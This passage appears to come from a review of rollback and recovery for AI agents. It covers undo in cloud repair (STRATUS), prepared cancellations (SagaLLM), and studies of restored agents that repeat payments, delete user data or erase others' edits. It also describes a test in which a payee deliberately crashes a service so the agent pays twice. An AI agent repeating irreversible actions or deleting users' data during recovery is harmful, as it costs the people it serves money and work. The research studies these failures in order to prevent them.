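If every undo works exactly, a repair can't leave the score higher than it was at the start. STRATUS makes exact undo more likely by letting only one agent change the system at a time, blocking commands it can't reverse, and moving files to a backup instead of deleting them. But the guarantee doesn't cover what happens during a repair. Customers of a real service might have been unable to place orders while the score stood at 30, and restoring the service wouldn't bring those orders back.

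Chen and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4o on two sets of simulated cloud failures, then tested it again with parts of its design removed. Times and costs are averages per problem.

| Test | Version | Solved | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab | Retry with undo | 9 of 13 | 812 s | $0.88 |
| AIOpsLab | Retry without undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 s | $0.93 |
| AIOpsLab | One attempt | 2 of 13 | 73 s | $0.16 |
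| ITBench | Retry with undo | 9 of 18 | 1,721 s | $6.11 |
| ITBench | Retry without undo | 9 of 18 | 1,712 s | $5.13 |
| ITBench | One attempt | 2 of 18 | 267 s | $0.72 |

On AIOpsLab, failed repairs tended to leave the system harder to fix, so an agent that undid them before retrying solved three times as many problems as one that didn't. It was also faster and cost slightly less. On ITBench, undo added about a dollar per problem and didn't help the agent solve any more of them. In eight of the ITBench problems, the agent could clear the fault just by restarting the failed components, which wouldn't work for a lasting fault such as a wrong setting.

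These tests are small and were run in simulated systems with a model that is now old. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review, lists four other agent systems for cloud operations that have reportedly been used in production, but notes that every report comes from the operator that built the agent.

The STRATUS figures are also the best available on the overhead of undo. Zhuang and colleagues don't report how much storage their checkpoints use or how much checkpointing slows the agent down.

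### Preparing cancellations in advance

Bookings and purchases often can't be undone exactly, so *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to agents by preparing a compensating action for each step in advance. The paper's example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne and back. If the Cologne hotel turns out to be full, the system cancels the train, the Berlin hotel and the outbound flight, in that order, and pays any fees. It also records which bookings depend on which, so it can replan only the affected part of the trip.

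In March 2025, Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM and four language models on planning problems that involved no real bookings, such as getting a family home for Thanksgiving dinner after a flight delay. Some of the models lost track of what had already happened. When a traffic warning arrived at 1:00 p.m., DeepSeek R1 sent a driver to the airport, though the driver had already arrived there at 12:40. SagaLLM keeps a permanent log of completed actions to prevent this. The paper discusses individual schedules but gives no success rates, so it doesn't show how often prepared cancellations work.

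Kang and colleagues included their own simplified version of SagaLLM's method in their customer-service tests of POLAR. It raised the average score in 7 of 18 combinations of model and business and lowered it in the other 11. Because they changed the method, these results may be weak evidence about the original.

### Paying twice

Ordinary programs usually avoid duplicate payments by attaching a unique identifier to each request. If the bank receives the same identifier twice, it returns the earlier result without paying again. This works because the program resends exactly the same request. But a restored agent writes the request anew, often with a new identifier, so the bank treats it as a new payment.

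Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, tested checkpoint restores with Claude Code running on the open model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank. In their example, the agent sends $500 to Bob, then crashes when Bob's receipt service returns a malformed reply. The harness restores the checkpoint from just before the transfer, and the agent pays Bob again. All ten trials with a restore produced a duplicate payment, while none of the ten without a restore did. Bob could cause the crash on purpose, and each payment would look legitimate in the bank's records.

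The setup was designed to trigger duplicate actions, so it doesn't show how often they happen in practice. Zheng and colleagues also found user reports of repeated actions or related faults in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed, including resent emails and repeated card charges. They propose having a small AI model compare each new request with a log of past ones, but they haven't tested this.

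In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied failures closer to everyday ones, using recorded runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps where agents act by writing short programs. A program might add an item to a cart, save an address and then crash while placing the order. The agent often rewrites the whole program and runs it again, even though the first two actions have already happened.

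Trofimov and Novikov estimate that about 25% of these recoveries did harm that remained at the end of the run, with a 95% interval of 16% to 34%. Of the 30 harmful cases in the main sample, 20 duplicated something, four deleted the user's data, and six made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. The rate was about 15% for models from 2025 and 2026, but nearly all of those cases came from one small open model. Agents rarely cleaned up the harm, which remained in 49 of 51 cases across the full sample.

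Asking the agent to supply identifiers didn't help. In a 17-case pilot, the same small model caused harm in six cases without identifiers and in five or seven with them, depending on how strictly the harness enforced their use. The model usually gave the repeated action a new identifier. Trofimov and Novikov cite a study of deliberately caused crashes in which agents did the same in 29 of 66 recoveries.

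The harness could instead compare the content of requests and refuse any it has seen before. Trofimov and Novikov calculate that this would have caught all the harmful actions in 14 to 18 of the 30 cases. But it would also have matched actions that the task required in 30 cases, most of them harmless. For example, if a firm pays the same supplier $500 every week, the harness would refuse the second payment.

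*Mnemosyne* (2026) describes a more promising design that ties each payment to the debt it settles. The system rejects a second charge for the same hotel deposit even if the request has a new identifier, but would treat two weekly invoices as separate debts.

The harness has to prevent duplicate actions and also find out whether the first attempt worked. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) tested actions whose confirmation was lost or late. Three simpler designs each repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials. The full design, which keeps a record of its actions and reconciles it after a crash, repeated none and recovered in all 100. Without the reconciliation, it still repeated none but never recovered, because it had no way to determine what had happened. Duplicate actions therefore look like a solvable engineering problem, at least where the receiving service can ignore repeats and report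 what it has done.

*UndoBench* (2026) tests recovery separately from skill at the task. It also found severe duplication after lost confirmations. The benchmark has only 12 groups of tasks, and most of its results come from two small models.

### Making the same mistake again

A restored agent may also repeat the decision that caused the error. Mainly for this reason, Wang and colleagues judged that a restore would have been enough in only 35 of 95 failed runs.

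AgentRewind's notes are meant to prevent this, and they seem to matter a great deal. Without them, the success rate with GPT-5.4 fell from 87.8% to 51.2%, again below the rate without rewinding. But the agent writes the notes itself, so if it misdiagnoses the problem, as agents often did in the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues annotated, the restored agent will try to fix the wrong thing.

### Errors found days later

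Few agent systems offer rollback. *Always-On Agents*, a June 2026 survey of agents with lasting memory, calls it the rarest capability. Of the 435 works it covers, 27 (about 6%) provide some form of rollback. The survey found much more work on storing and retrieving information than on recovering from errors in it. It isn't exhaustive, and it covers research more than products.

Effects outside the system are the hardest to reverse, and according to the survey, recovery can send a payment a second time. When an agent has lasting memory, information from a deleted record can also survive in material derived from it. If the bookkeeping agent summarised its notes every night, the wrong exchange rate could remain in Tuesday's summary after somebody corrected Monday's note.

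No published test seems to cover an error discovered days later, after other people have built on the result. AgentRewind goes back only within the run where the mistake happened. STRATUS decides whether to undo a repair after at most 20 commands, and keeps other agents from changing the system in the meantime. The payment tests end when the agent finishes. DART may be the closest system. According to Trofimov and Novikov, it checks whether a rollback is still valid for later steps that have already used the result.

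The delay matters because AgentRewind returns the folder to its earlier state regardless of who has changed it since, so it could erase other people's edits, as the simple restore did in Waghmare and Sufi's file test. The agent could redo three days of its own work with some computing time. But if the owner had spent Wednesday afternoon correcting suppliers' details in the ledger, redoing those corrections would take another afternoon, assuming anyone noticed they were gone.
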